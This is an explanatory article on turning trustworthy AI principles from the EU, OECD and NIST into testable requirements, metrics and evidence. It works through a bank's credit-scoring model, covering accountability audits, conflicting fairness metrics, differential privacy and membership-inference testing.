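# Turning trustworthy AI principles into technical requirements, and matching them to explanation and robustness methods

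## Trustworthy AI principles and the vocabulary for breaking them down

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Since about 2017, governments, companies, standards bodies and universities have published lists of principles for such systems, most of which include fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and some form of reliability. These principles set aims without specifying what an engineer should build or an auditor should check. Much policy work and research has therefore tried to break them down, first into duties for a particular system, then into measurable characteristics, and then into techniques that secure or demonstrate those characteristics.

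### A bank's credit-scoring model

Much of this work concerns machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose a bank has to decide which loan applicants to accept. Its records show each earlier borrower's income, debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), and years at their current address, and whether they repaid. The first three are features, meaning inputs to the model. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes in the records. The trained model then turns an applicant's three features into a prediction, which here is an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank declines anyone whose predicted chance is below a cut-off of, say, 80 percent.

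The bank's model combines several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the income above 30,000 euros? is the debt ratio below 0.4?) that ends in an estimate. Anyone can read a single tree from top to bottom, but no loan officer could trace how all the trees together produced the figure of 71 percent for one applicant. The model is a black-box model because a person cannot follow the path from input to output by inspection, even if nothing is secret and the bank prints out every tree.

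The applicant with 71 percent will want to know why the bank rejected the application. A regulator may ask whether "years at current address" works as a stand-in for age or recent immigration. The bank's risk department will worry about whether the predictions remain accurate in a recession. Each of these concerns falls under a different principle. Credit scoring is also one of the uses that the EU's 2024 AI Act treats as high-risk.

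### The EU guidelines and their assessment list

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) were written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the Commission set up in June 2018. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They base the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which is roughly openness about what a system does and why. From these principles the group derived seven requirements: accountability; transparency; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety; societal and environmental well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

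The seven requirements follow only loosely from the four principles. Human oversight follows fairly directly from autonomy, and the group ties privacy to the prevention of harm, but it bases societal well-being on both fairness and the prevention of harm. The seven are also broad for requirements. If a requirement must be specific enough for someone to check, then "technical robustness and safety" is still a principle.

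The guidelines came with a first list of questions for checking a system, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. The group collected reactions through fifty company interviews, two public questionnaires and an online forum, and in July 2020 it published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It is a self-assessment tool, and a bank filling it in would work through questions such as these:

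- On fairness: is your definition of fairness in common use, did you consider others, did you consult the communities affected, and do you have metrics to test the definition you chose?
- On accuracy: do you monitor and document it, and do you tell users what level to expect?
- On explainability: did you explain the system's decisions to its users, and do you keep surveying them to see whether they understand?

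Some of the most useful advice is in the footnotes. According to one, accuracy, the share of predictions a model gets right, may be the wrong measure for a given application, and it may help to track false positives and false negatives too. If 95 of every 100 applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone is right 95 percent of the time but is of no use to the bank.

The two explainability questions cover less. The High-Level Expert Group on AI introduces them by arguing that people affected by a decision must be able to understand it in order to contest it, yet both questions concern users. In the bank, the user is the loan officer. The group calls the declined applicant a "subject", and neither question mentions subjects. For black-box models, where a particular output can't always be explained, the group relies instead on traceability (being able to trace which data and which model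 led to a decision), auditability, and honest communication about what the system can do.

ALTAI does not specify a fairness metric or a value that any metric should reach. A bank could truthfully answer yes to every fairness question and still have chosen a poor definition of fairness, a weak metric and a lenient pass mark. The group seems to have understood this, since it declines to guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements.

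### How far the lists agree

Six weeks after the EU guidelines appeared, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, which the member countries revised in May 2024. It is not legally binding. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising. Set side by side, the three lists look like this:

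| European Commission, 2019 | OECD, 2024 text | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A safeguard under human rights and democratic values | No heading; human intervention comes under validity and safety |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Part of human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
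| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No heading |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

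Responsible AI UK's workshop report *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an emerging consensus across organisations and jurisdictions on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. This is roughly accurate for the principles' headings, though the claim is weakest for human oversight.

The lists sort the same material under different headings. The EU group put traceability under transparency, while the OECD moved it to accountability in the 2024 revision. So if the bank logs which version of the model scored which applicant, the log counts towards transparency in one framework and accountability in the other. The difference matters once someone uses a heading to decide which tests to run or which team is responsible for them.

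NIST has tried to align the frameworks with crosswalks, tables that pair the items of one framework with those of another. Its *Crosswalk*, a draft for comment, matches the agency's seven characteristics with the OECD principles, the EU AI Act and two American documents. The draft is dated because it uses the Act as the Commission first proposed it and the OECD's wording from before 2024. It also has rows only for the NIST characteristics, so it omits the OECD's principle of inclusive growth and well-being. NIST's index, *Crosswalk Documents*, lists several more crosswalks, including one to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. A crosswalk of this kind pairs terms, but it does not show whether a test that satisfies one framework would also satisfy the other, which is harder to establish.

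### A count across 100 documents

In *Never trust, always verify*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) gathered 100 reports published between 2017 and 2022 by governments, companies, universities and international bodies, choosing them for reliability, recency and geographical spread. They took a set of trustworthy AI principles from each report, searched the sets in Excel with patterns such as "\*Transparen\*" and "\*Fair\*", and counted the matches by continent. Transparency was the most cited principle, and privacy and human rights appeared on every continent the study covered.

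The headline finding is believable, but the regional detail is unreliable. The two authors report that explainability is missing from South America and Africa, yet the sample of records they print includes Colombia's national framework, which lists "explanation" among its principles, a word that a search for "explainab" would miss. They count safety among the principles present in South America and later report it absent there. The printed sample also includes the IEEE's principles and the Indian government's principles twice each, which would inflate the tallies if the full dataset has similar duplicates. They also quote a margin of error of 8.25 percent at 90 percent confidence, a figure better suited to a random sample from a known population than to documents that two people picked by hand.

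From this count and a companion study, Tidjon and Khomh arrived at 12 properties that a trustworthy system should have: accountability, explainability, fairness, human rights, inclusiveness, privacy, responsibility, safety, security, sustainability, transparency and well-being. Eleven of these were the most widespread in the companion study. Tidjon and Khomh added sustainability, which mainly concerns energy use and carbon emissions, because they found it missing from documents in Asia, Africa and Oceania. Their search terms included robustness, reliability and accuracy, but none of these is among the 12, so the list has no obvious heading for whether the bank's predictions are right.

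The count is now of historical interest. It predates the final AI Act and the NIST framework, and it measures only how popular each word was among people who write principles. Two institutions that both use the word "fairness" may have incompatible tests for it in mind, or no test at all.

### From principle to evidence

Lists of trustworthy AI principles tend to mix seven levels, and separating them helps show what an institution has in mind. The bank example below follows one principle, reliability, through all seven. Its numbers are invented.

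| Level | What kind of thing it is | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim, with no indication of how to meet it | Reliability |
| Requirement | A checkable statement of what a system or its provider must do or achieve | Predicted chances of repayment must match how often borrowers actually repay |
| Property | A characteristic of a model, system or explanation | Calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right |
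| Metric | A procedure that assigns a number to the property | Sort past loans into ten bands by predicted chance; take the largest gap between the average prediction and the actual repayment rate |
| Threshold | The value of the metric at which the requirement counts as met | A gap of at most 3 percentage points |
| Method | A technique that secures the property or demonstrates it | Adjust the predictions to fit recent repayment records |
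| Evidence | A record that someone outside the team can examine | A test report with the model version, the loans used and the gap in each band |

(The threshold is not the bank's 80 percent cut-off. The cut-off sorts applicants and the threshold judges the model.)

A principle expresses a value, which people can debate but not measure. A requirement is an obligation that someone must have the authority or willingness to impose. Calibration is a property of the model, whether or not anyone cares about it. The metric and the threshold are choices. The metric could use twenty bands instead of ten, or the average gap instead of the largest, and the figure 3 doesn't follow from the idea of reliability. NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and their precise threshold values to human judgment.

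The evidence at the bottom therefore supports the principle at the top only if every link between them holds. In the bank's case, one link is weak because the bank knows only whether accepted applicants repaid. A test on past loans cannot show that the model is calibrated for the applicants it declines.

Even experts can lose track of these levels. Tidjon and Khomh propose "Key Ethics Indicators", metrics for tracking principles during a project, and give examples for six of their twelve properties. Under explainability, however, they cite the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, which are methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, not metrics. SHAP might attribute most of the declined applicant's low score to the debt ratio, which would give the bank an explanation. The bank would still need a separate metric for that explanation's faithfulness, the property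 of accurately reflecting what the model did.

### One word at several levels

Trustworthy AI frameworks use "robustness" in several senses. The EU's expert group lists "robust" as one of the three components of trustworthy AI, alongside "lawful" and "ethical", and there it covers a system's fit with its social environment as well as its technical behaviour. One level down, the group uses the word again in "technical robustness and safety", which covers security, safety, accuracy, reliability and fall-back plans. The OECD uses it in the title of a principle that says a system should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable risk under normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.

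NIST uses "robustness" much more narrowly. It treats robustness as one part of "valid and reliable" and takes its definition from an international standard, which defines it as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". That is close to a property in the sense of the table above, since someone could choose the circumstances and measure the performance. ALTAI makes accuracy part of technical robustness, while NIST lists the two side by side and notes that they can conflict. The EU list covers deliberate attacks under robustness, while NIST covers them mainly under "secure and resilient".

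Suppose the bank's board asks for a robust model. A team working from NIST's definition might test the model on loans from a recession year and compare its error rates with those of a normal year. Under the OECD's principle, the team would also need to consider foreseeable misuse, such as applicants overstating their income. The EU list, ALTAI, would add attacks on the model itself, including model inversion, which it describes in two ways. Its question on attacks describes model inversion as working out a model's parameters, while its glossary describes it as inferring information about the training data. The bank would need different tests for each, because the first attack would let a competitor copy its model and the second would expose past borrowers' finances.

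## How a principle is turned into a requirement that can be tested

Engineers were turning values into specifications long before anyone wrote principles for AI. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, described the procedure as a "values hierarchy", with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) retells one of his examples, the design of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The design requirements under that norm are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 percent of the area, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

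A value in this sense is a principle. Norms and design requirements are both requirements, though a norm such as "enough living space" is usually too vague to test.

Van de Poel uses "specification" for the step down from a value to a requirement. This step adds content that the value does not contain, and it depends on the setting. Each level of the hierarchy is there for the sake of the one above it. The floor area is there for the sake of living space, and the living space for the sake of welfare. Van de Poel (2024) points out in *Design for values* that a designer can build the hierarchy from either end. Starting at the bottom means asking what each requirement of an existing product is for, which can bring out values that nobody had written down.

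"For the sake of" covers several kinds of link. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four. For a bank that wants to be accountable for its credit decisions, they might look like this:

- A means to the end: a complaints officer who can overturn a refusal.
- A goal that contributes to it: answering every complaint within ten days.
- Something that enables it without contributing directly: a log of every score.
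- The removal of an obstacle: striking a secrecy clause from the contract with the software supplier.

An enabler is easily mistaken for a means. For example, a log provides the evidence a complaints officer needs to answer a complaint, but keeping a log does not itself answer the complaint.

### What makes a specification adequate

The higher levels do not logically determine the lower ones. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, stakeholders specify privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure, and then specify consent as an explicit opt-in. In another setting, the same three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant.

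Principles are hard to turn into requirements partly because people mean different things by the same value. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need an interface for choosing who sees their data, and the app needs a database to record their choices. On another view, privacy means that information flows only where people find it appropriate, such as to their doctor but not their employer, and the designers must settle those rules in advance and build them in. Van de Poel calls the choice between such readings conceptualisation. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the usual three-level diagram for leaving out this step and proposes a fourth level for it. That seems right, since two teams with different ideas of privacy will otherwise end up arguing about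 technical details, such as databases, instead of what they mean by privacy.

Van de Poel's tests of a good specification therefore require judgement. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and what someone has to do. The hen requirement is specific, but 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and it is hard to believe that this is enough for a hen's welfare. At the Delft lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach doesn't cover it.

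*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes the same gap in computational terms. A norm is a condition that a system either fulfils or doesn't, while a value is an objective that conduct can promote or undermine to different degrees. A set of norms may fail to promote the values behind it, so a farm could pass every inspection even though its hens are miserable.

### Working versions of the procedure

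Several groups have built versions of this procedure for AI. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. In 2021, Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published an assessment catalogue with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

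Other versions come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes and documents what a system must do. *POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) offers developers a set of searchable spreadsheets. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining two existing methods, PerSpecML (a catalogue of 60 concerns that arise in machine learning projects) and AMDiRE (a set of templates for requirements documents).

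| | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCIO model | A value, such as transparency | Regulators, providers and other stakeholders, by negotiation | A grade for each value, for example A to G | Choice of criteria and indicators; what each grade demands |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI application and the harm it could do | The developer sets targets; an assessor reviews them | A documented case that the remaining risks are acceptable | How serious a failure would be; which targets suffice |
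| POLARIS | A principle, a development phase, and a threat or a purpose for explaining | The developer, choosing from a list | Actions to carry out | Which guidelines the framework's makers kept; which actions the developer picks |
| PerSpecML with AMDiRE | Stakeholders' concerns and legal texts | People in assigned roles, such as a legal expert | Requirements documents | Which concerns to record; how to trade them off and word them |

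In the VCIO model, criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. Indicators are questions used to check whether the system meets a criterion, and observables are the graded answers. For transparency, one indicator is whether the origin of the data is documented, and the answers range from comprehensive logging to none. An observable serves as both a metric and a threshold, mostly expressed in words instead of numbers.

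The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledges that each level needs new value judgements. It borrows the example of a lake whose phosphate level indicates water quality. Low phosphate is good for drinking water but worse for the fish, so the town and the fishermen will disagree about whether a reading is good, even if a chemist measures it perfectly.

The group also recommends combining the answers through minimum requirements rather than averaging, because it considers every indicator necessary and does not think one can make up for another. If a bank gets an A for its logs and a G for having no complaints channel, averaging would give it a D, whereas minimum requirements would keep its overall grade low until it added the channel. The group acknowledges that this gives a provider little reason to improve on one indicator while a worse result on another limits the overall grade.

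One weakness is that the grade does not depend on how the system is used. Regulators are meant to account for context by requiring a higher grade for riskier uses, such as at least a B. But credit scoring, for example, may need different questions rather than a higher grade on the same ones. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand reach a similar view in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), after applying the model to a robot that scouts for radiological hazards and to a face-swapping app. They conclude that a common blueprint must be adapted to each use. Hillerbrand was also a member of the group that wrote the original model. The paper adds a level of principles below values, because principles guide action while values only identify what is good. This makes the chain easier for developers to follow, but adds another step that cannot be derived by deduction alone.

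The Fraunhofer catalogue starts from a particular application. The developer rates the possible harm in each dimension as low, medium or high, and a dimension with low potential harm needs little more than a justification. For the others, the developer sets targets, with numbers where possible, and documents the measures taken for the data, the model, the software around it and its operation. The bank would have to choose its own fairness metric and defend the choice to an assessor. This approach suits the setting better than a universal grade, but it makes two banks' results hard to compare.

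Baldassarre and colleagues built POLARIS, which gives its users instructions, after reviewing 138 frameworks and surveying 34 practitioners. Only 5.7 percent of the frameworks covered every phase of software development. A developer who is designing a system and worries about poisoning, the corruption of training data by an attacker, can filter the POLARIS security sheet and find the advice to make sure that data sources are reliable. The advice is practical, but it doesn't define how reliable a source must be, so the developer has a method but no requirement for it to meet and no metric to check it with. Villamizar and colleagues object that POLARIS gives no concrete way to specify requirements. Their criticism has some weight because Kalinowski co-wrote both their paper and the POLARIS paper.

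Their own proposal has not yet been tested. In its example, a team building a hiring platform records the rule that every model decision must come with a plain-language explanation. This wording lets a tester check that an explanation exists, but not whether it is true. The robustness entry requires the system to cope with disturbed inputs, but doesn't specify the size of the disturbance or the performance to maintain. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes into more detail, breaking goals into tasks with preconditions and triggering events, though someone still has to decide whether those tasks are enough. Its template also has space for a formal specification of each goal.

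### Assurance cases

Every step involves judgement, so an outsider needs to see the steps. Safety engineers use an assurance case for this, which is a structured argument that runs from a claim through sub-claims to evidence. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires an argument of this kind. In *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024) apply the format to the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They work at Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute of the one that produced the catalogue.

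The argument is drawn as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The main claim is at the top. A strategy node describes how the sub-claims support it, and the branches end in evidence. Other nodes record the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for including it.

One of Heidemann and colleagues' trees concerns a self-parking car with a component for reading traffic signs. To support its claim that the parking system is traceable, the company that assembles the system guarantees that it has integrated the sign reader's logging and monitoring functions and can supply documentation on how the parts interact. These guarantees assume that the sign reader came with logging functions and adequate documentation of its design and permitted use. The researchers call such a pairing of assumptions and guarantees a contract. A supplier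 should guarantee what its customer assumes, so any assumption that nobody guarantees leaves a gap in the argument.

The format cannot make a vague claim precise. In another of their examples, on classifying medical images, the developer guarantees "high-quality" saliency maps (heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced an output). The developer does not say how quality is measured, and the evidence comes from its own documentation. Still, a sceptic can point to the node in the tree that contains this claim, which is difficult to do with a completed questionnaire.

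### Accountability in the credit model

Tools made for developers tend to omit accountability. It isn't one of the Fraunhofer catalogue's six dimensions. Baldassarre and colleagues left out responsibility, which they considered infrequent and poorly defined, although the survey of guidelines they relied on found it in more than half of the documents. When a software team tried POLARIS on an image recognition project, they pointed out that some guidelines required changes in company policy and could not be carried out during development. The researchers removed those guidelines.

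The bank therefore has to build this branch itself, starting with a definition of accountability. The AI Ethics Impact Group describes accountability as the willingness or obligation to assume responsibility. Its forward-looking side covers who must do what, and its backward-looking side includes liability and redress. The bank might adopt the norm that it must be able to reconstruct and answer for every refusal. This norm is an appropriate response to the value but not a sufficient one, because it leaves out compensation and borrowers whom the bank accepted for loans they could never repay. The bank would need further norms for those.

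Three requirements follow, with invented details:

- **Logs.** For every application, the system records the feature values that the model received, the model version, the predicted chance of repayment, the cut-off in force, the decision, and any change that a loan officer made.
- **Model versions.** The bank keeps every version it has used, together with the code that prepares the inputs, in a form that it can run again.
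- **Named responsibility.** A named manager approves each version. A named officer answers each applicant who challenges a refusal, within ten working days, and has the power to reopen the decision.

European standard-setters are drafting a standard for such logs. For the other two requirements, the bank could borrow from *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a 2022 revision of the VCIO model by VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Its top grade for development records requires version control and the ability to restore an earlier version, while the next grade down requires version control but not the ability to restore. For complaints, a provider earns the top grade if it has a contact point that can give people individual information and force a review of the system.

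To test the requirement, an auditor draws 100 of last year's refusals at random from the loan files, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any refusal the system failed to record. For each one, the auditor restores the recorded model version, enters the logged features and compares the result with the recorded prediction. The refusal of the applicant with 71 percent passes if the restored model gives 71 percent again and the log shows a cut-off of 80. The auditor also compares the logged features with the application form, because the model would reproduce the recorded score even if the applicant's income had been mistyped. The metric is the share of refusals that pass, and the bank might set the threshold at 100 percent.

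Even if the bank can reconstruct every refusal in a random sample of 100, there may be others it cannot. If a share *p* of all refusals cannot be reconstructed, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)^100. For *p* = 1 percent, this is 0.37, so the auditor would miss the problem more than a third of the time. The chance falls to 5 percent only when *p* reaches about 3 percent. A bank that refuses 20,000 people a year could therefore pass and still have nearly 600 refusals that it cannot reconstruct. To have the same 5 percent chance of missing the problem when *p* is 1 percent, the auditor would need to sample about 300 refusals.

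In an assurance case, the norm is the main claim, the three requirements are the sub-claims, and the auditor's report is evidence for the logs and the model versions. If the bank bought its model, the case also includes the assumption that the supplier delivers each version in a form the bank can run, and the supplier's contract should guarantee this.

Reconstruction covers only half of the norm, because someone must also answer for the refusal. The auditor can test part of this by sending in trial complaints and counting how many get a timely reply from a person with the power to reopen the case. This also yields a number, but it describes the bank rather than the model. If the bank sold its model to a lender that kept no logs and put nobody in charge, the decision trees and their calibration on the same loans would be the same, but there would no longer be any accountability.

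Heidemann and colleagues nevertheless list accountability among the quality attributes of an AI product, which works for traceability but little else. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) has a similar limit, because the lowest level of its hierarchy consists of requirements on a system's inputs and outputs, which cannot express a manager's duty to answer for decisions. Traceability itself is mostly a property of the logging and storage around the model. The rest of accountability is organisational and covers who approves a version, who may overturn a refusal, and who pays when the bank was wrong. Only one of the five accountability criteria in the AI Ethics Impact Group's original table is headed as technical measures. Another concerns whether staff can admit mistakes without excessive punishment, which an auditor would have to learn by talking to them.

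## How fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability are made measurable

Researchers have developed more metrics for fairness, privacy, reliability and the part of transparency that concerns explanations than for accountability, which is mostly a matter of organisation. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, reviewed 183 publications on six requirements for trustworthy AI. They concluded that established metrics may be suitable for technical requirements such as robustness, but that human-centred requirements need an assessment that also weighs ethical, legal and cultural factors. Fairness needs this wider assessment even though it has many established metrics, because those metrics conflict.

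### Three definitions of fair lending

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 people from group B apply to the bank for a loan. In group A, 80 of them would repay, and in group B, 50 would. These shares, 80 and 50 percent, are the groups' base rates. Three common metrics compare how the bank treats the two groups:

- Demographic parity holds if the bank approves the same share of each group, so that P(approved) is equal in A and B.
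- Equalised odds holds if the bank approves the same share of each group's good payers and the same share of each group's bad payers, so that P(approved | repays) and P(approved | defaults) are both equal.
- Predictive parity holds if the same share of approved applicants repay in each group, so that P(repays | approved) is equal.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which in lending applies only to people who repay their loans.

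Now suppose that in both groups the bank approves 90 percent of the good payers, and 90 percent of the people it approves repay. The rest is arithmetic:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Good payers approved (90 percent) | 72 | 45 |
| Everyone approved, if 90 percent of them repay | 80 | 50 |
| Bad payers approved | 8 | 5 |
| Share of bad payers approved | 40 percent | 10 percent |

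Predictive parity and equal opportunity hold, but equalised odds fails because a bad payer in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Demographic parity also fails, because the approval rate is 80 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of good payers approved and *v* the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

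share of bad payers approved = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

For group A this is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for group B it is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1. Because *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, the difference comes entirely from the base rates. The bank could lower group A's figure to 10 percent if it could identify and decline six more of that group's bad payers. But then 72 of the 74 people approved in group A would repay, which is 97 percent, compared with 90 percent in group B, so predictive parity would no longer hold. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if nobody the bank approves defaults.

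Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for bad payers in both groups. Call these averages *g* and *b*. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so

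0.8 = 0.8*g* + 0.2*b* in group A

0.5 = 0.5*g* + 0.5*b* in group B

The only solution is *g* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means the model would have to give every good payer a score of 100 percent and every bad payer a score of 0. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

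Both papers discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that predictive parity held. Both sides' figures could be correct because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in Chouldechova's data.

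*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in some way the list omits. The theorem uses a very broad notion of possible unfairness, which includes any difference between the groups' data. Two groups of a bank's customers may differ in average commuting distance, for example, without the bank having wronged anyone. But the theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness based on five passed tests.

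### Why choosing a fairness metric is an ethical decision

The proofs show which combinations of metrics the bank cannot have, but which metric it should keep depends on whose losses matter most. Equal opportunity means that the bank wrongly refuses people who would have repaid at the same rate in each group. It is less clear whether approving bad payers is a mistake in their favour. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the standard metrics implicitly treat approval as equally good, or equally bad, for people who repay and people who default. The same figures of 40 and 10 percent could mean that the bank is favouring group A's bad payers, if a loan is a welcome chance, or harming them, if it ends in debt collection.

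Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model, which would approve 80 people from group A and 50 from group B. A defender could reply that past discrimination in hiring or lending may have made it harder for group B to repay, in which case a metric that takes repayment as given would perpetuate the disadvantage. This disagreement is about ethics, which fits Chouldechova's description of fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

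The choice of fairness rule also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate a lender's profit under each rule, assuming that it profits from borrowers with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalised odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Under the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to get a loan than white applicants who would not have defaulted. The other three rules used separate cut-offs for each race, which would probably count as illegal unequal treatment in the United States.

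Lawmakers and regulators sometimes make part of the choice. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the rule from employment law into fairness research generally. Group B's approval rate is 62.5 percent of group A's, so the bank would fail. But in 2026 the US consumer finance regulator removed the "effects test" from its fair lending rules (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). That test allowed challenges to a lending practice for its effects on a group, whatever the lender intended. The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.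 Two organisations sued over the rule change in October, according to a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The bank's 62.5 percent may therefore have different legal consequences than it did before the change.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio may have an impact. Approval rates of 80 and 50 percent are 30 points apart, while rates of 8 and 5 percent are only 3 points apart, but the ratio is the same. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) observes that most fairness metrics assess a model together with its cut-off, so the bank could change its fairness results by moving the cut-off from 80 to 75 percent without changing the model.

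The bank has no repayment data on the people it declined. It can still calculate demographic parity, which needs no repayment data, and predictive parity, which needs it only for approved applicants. To calculate equalised odds, it would have to estimate whether the declined applicants would have repaid. The bank might easily choose predictive parity just because it has the data.

Even with complete data, the metrics described above cannot show a regulator whether "years at current address" works as a stand-in for immigration status. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which the scores, group memberships and outcomes follow the same statistical pattern. In one, the most accurate score adjusts directly for a person's group, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines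 who can repay. Many people would object to the group adjustment and accept the use of wealth, yet every metric gives the same result for both. Someone therefore has to find out why the feature predicts repayment.

### Differential privacy and membership inference

The bank trained its model on past borrowers' records, and someone with access to the model may be able to learn about those borrowers from it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

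P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

Differential privacy requires that a bank would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without any given borrower's data. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, to a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7. If a neighbour initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a person borrowed from the bank, seeing the model can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 percent. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52.5 percent. Setting ε = 10 gives almost no protection, because the odds could reach 22,000 to 1.

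To get such a guarantee, developers cap the influence that any one person's data can have on the model and add random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Many practical versions also allow a small probability, δ, that the limit does not hold. The epsilons add up across training runs, so if the bank retrains its model every month on overlapping records, each time with ε = 1, the simplest bound for the year is ε = 12.

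Membership-inference testing measures privacy by trying to work out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. This is often possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An auditor might take 1,000 training records and 1,000 similar records that were kept out of training, and flag every record on which the model is unusually confident. Suppose this flags 60 of the training records and 10 of the others. The auditor has classified only 52.5 percent of the records correctly, barely better than guessing, but 60 of the 70 flagged records really were in the training data. Testers should therefore report how many training records an attack finds at a low rate of false alarms, as well as its average accuracy.

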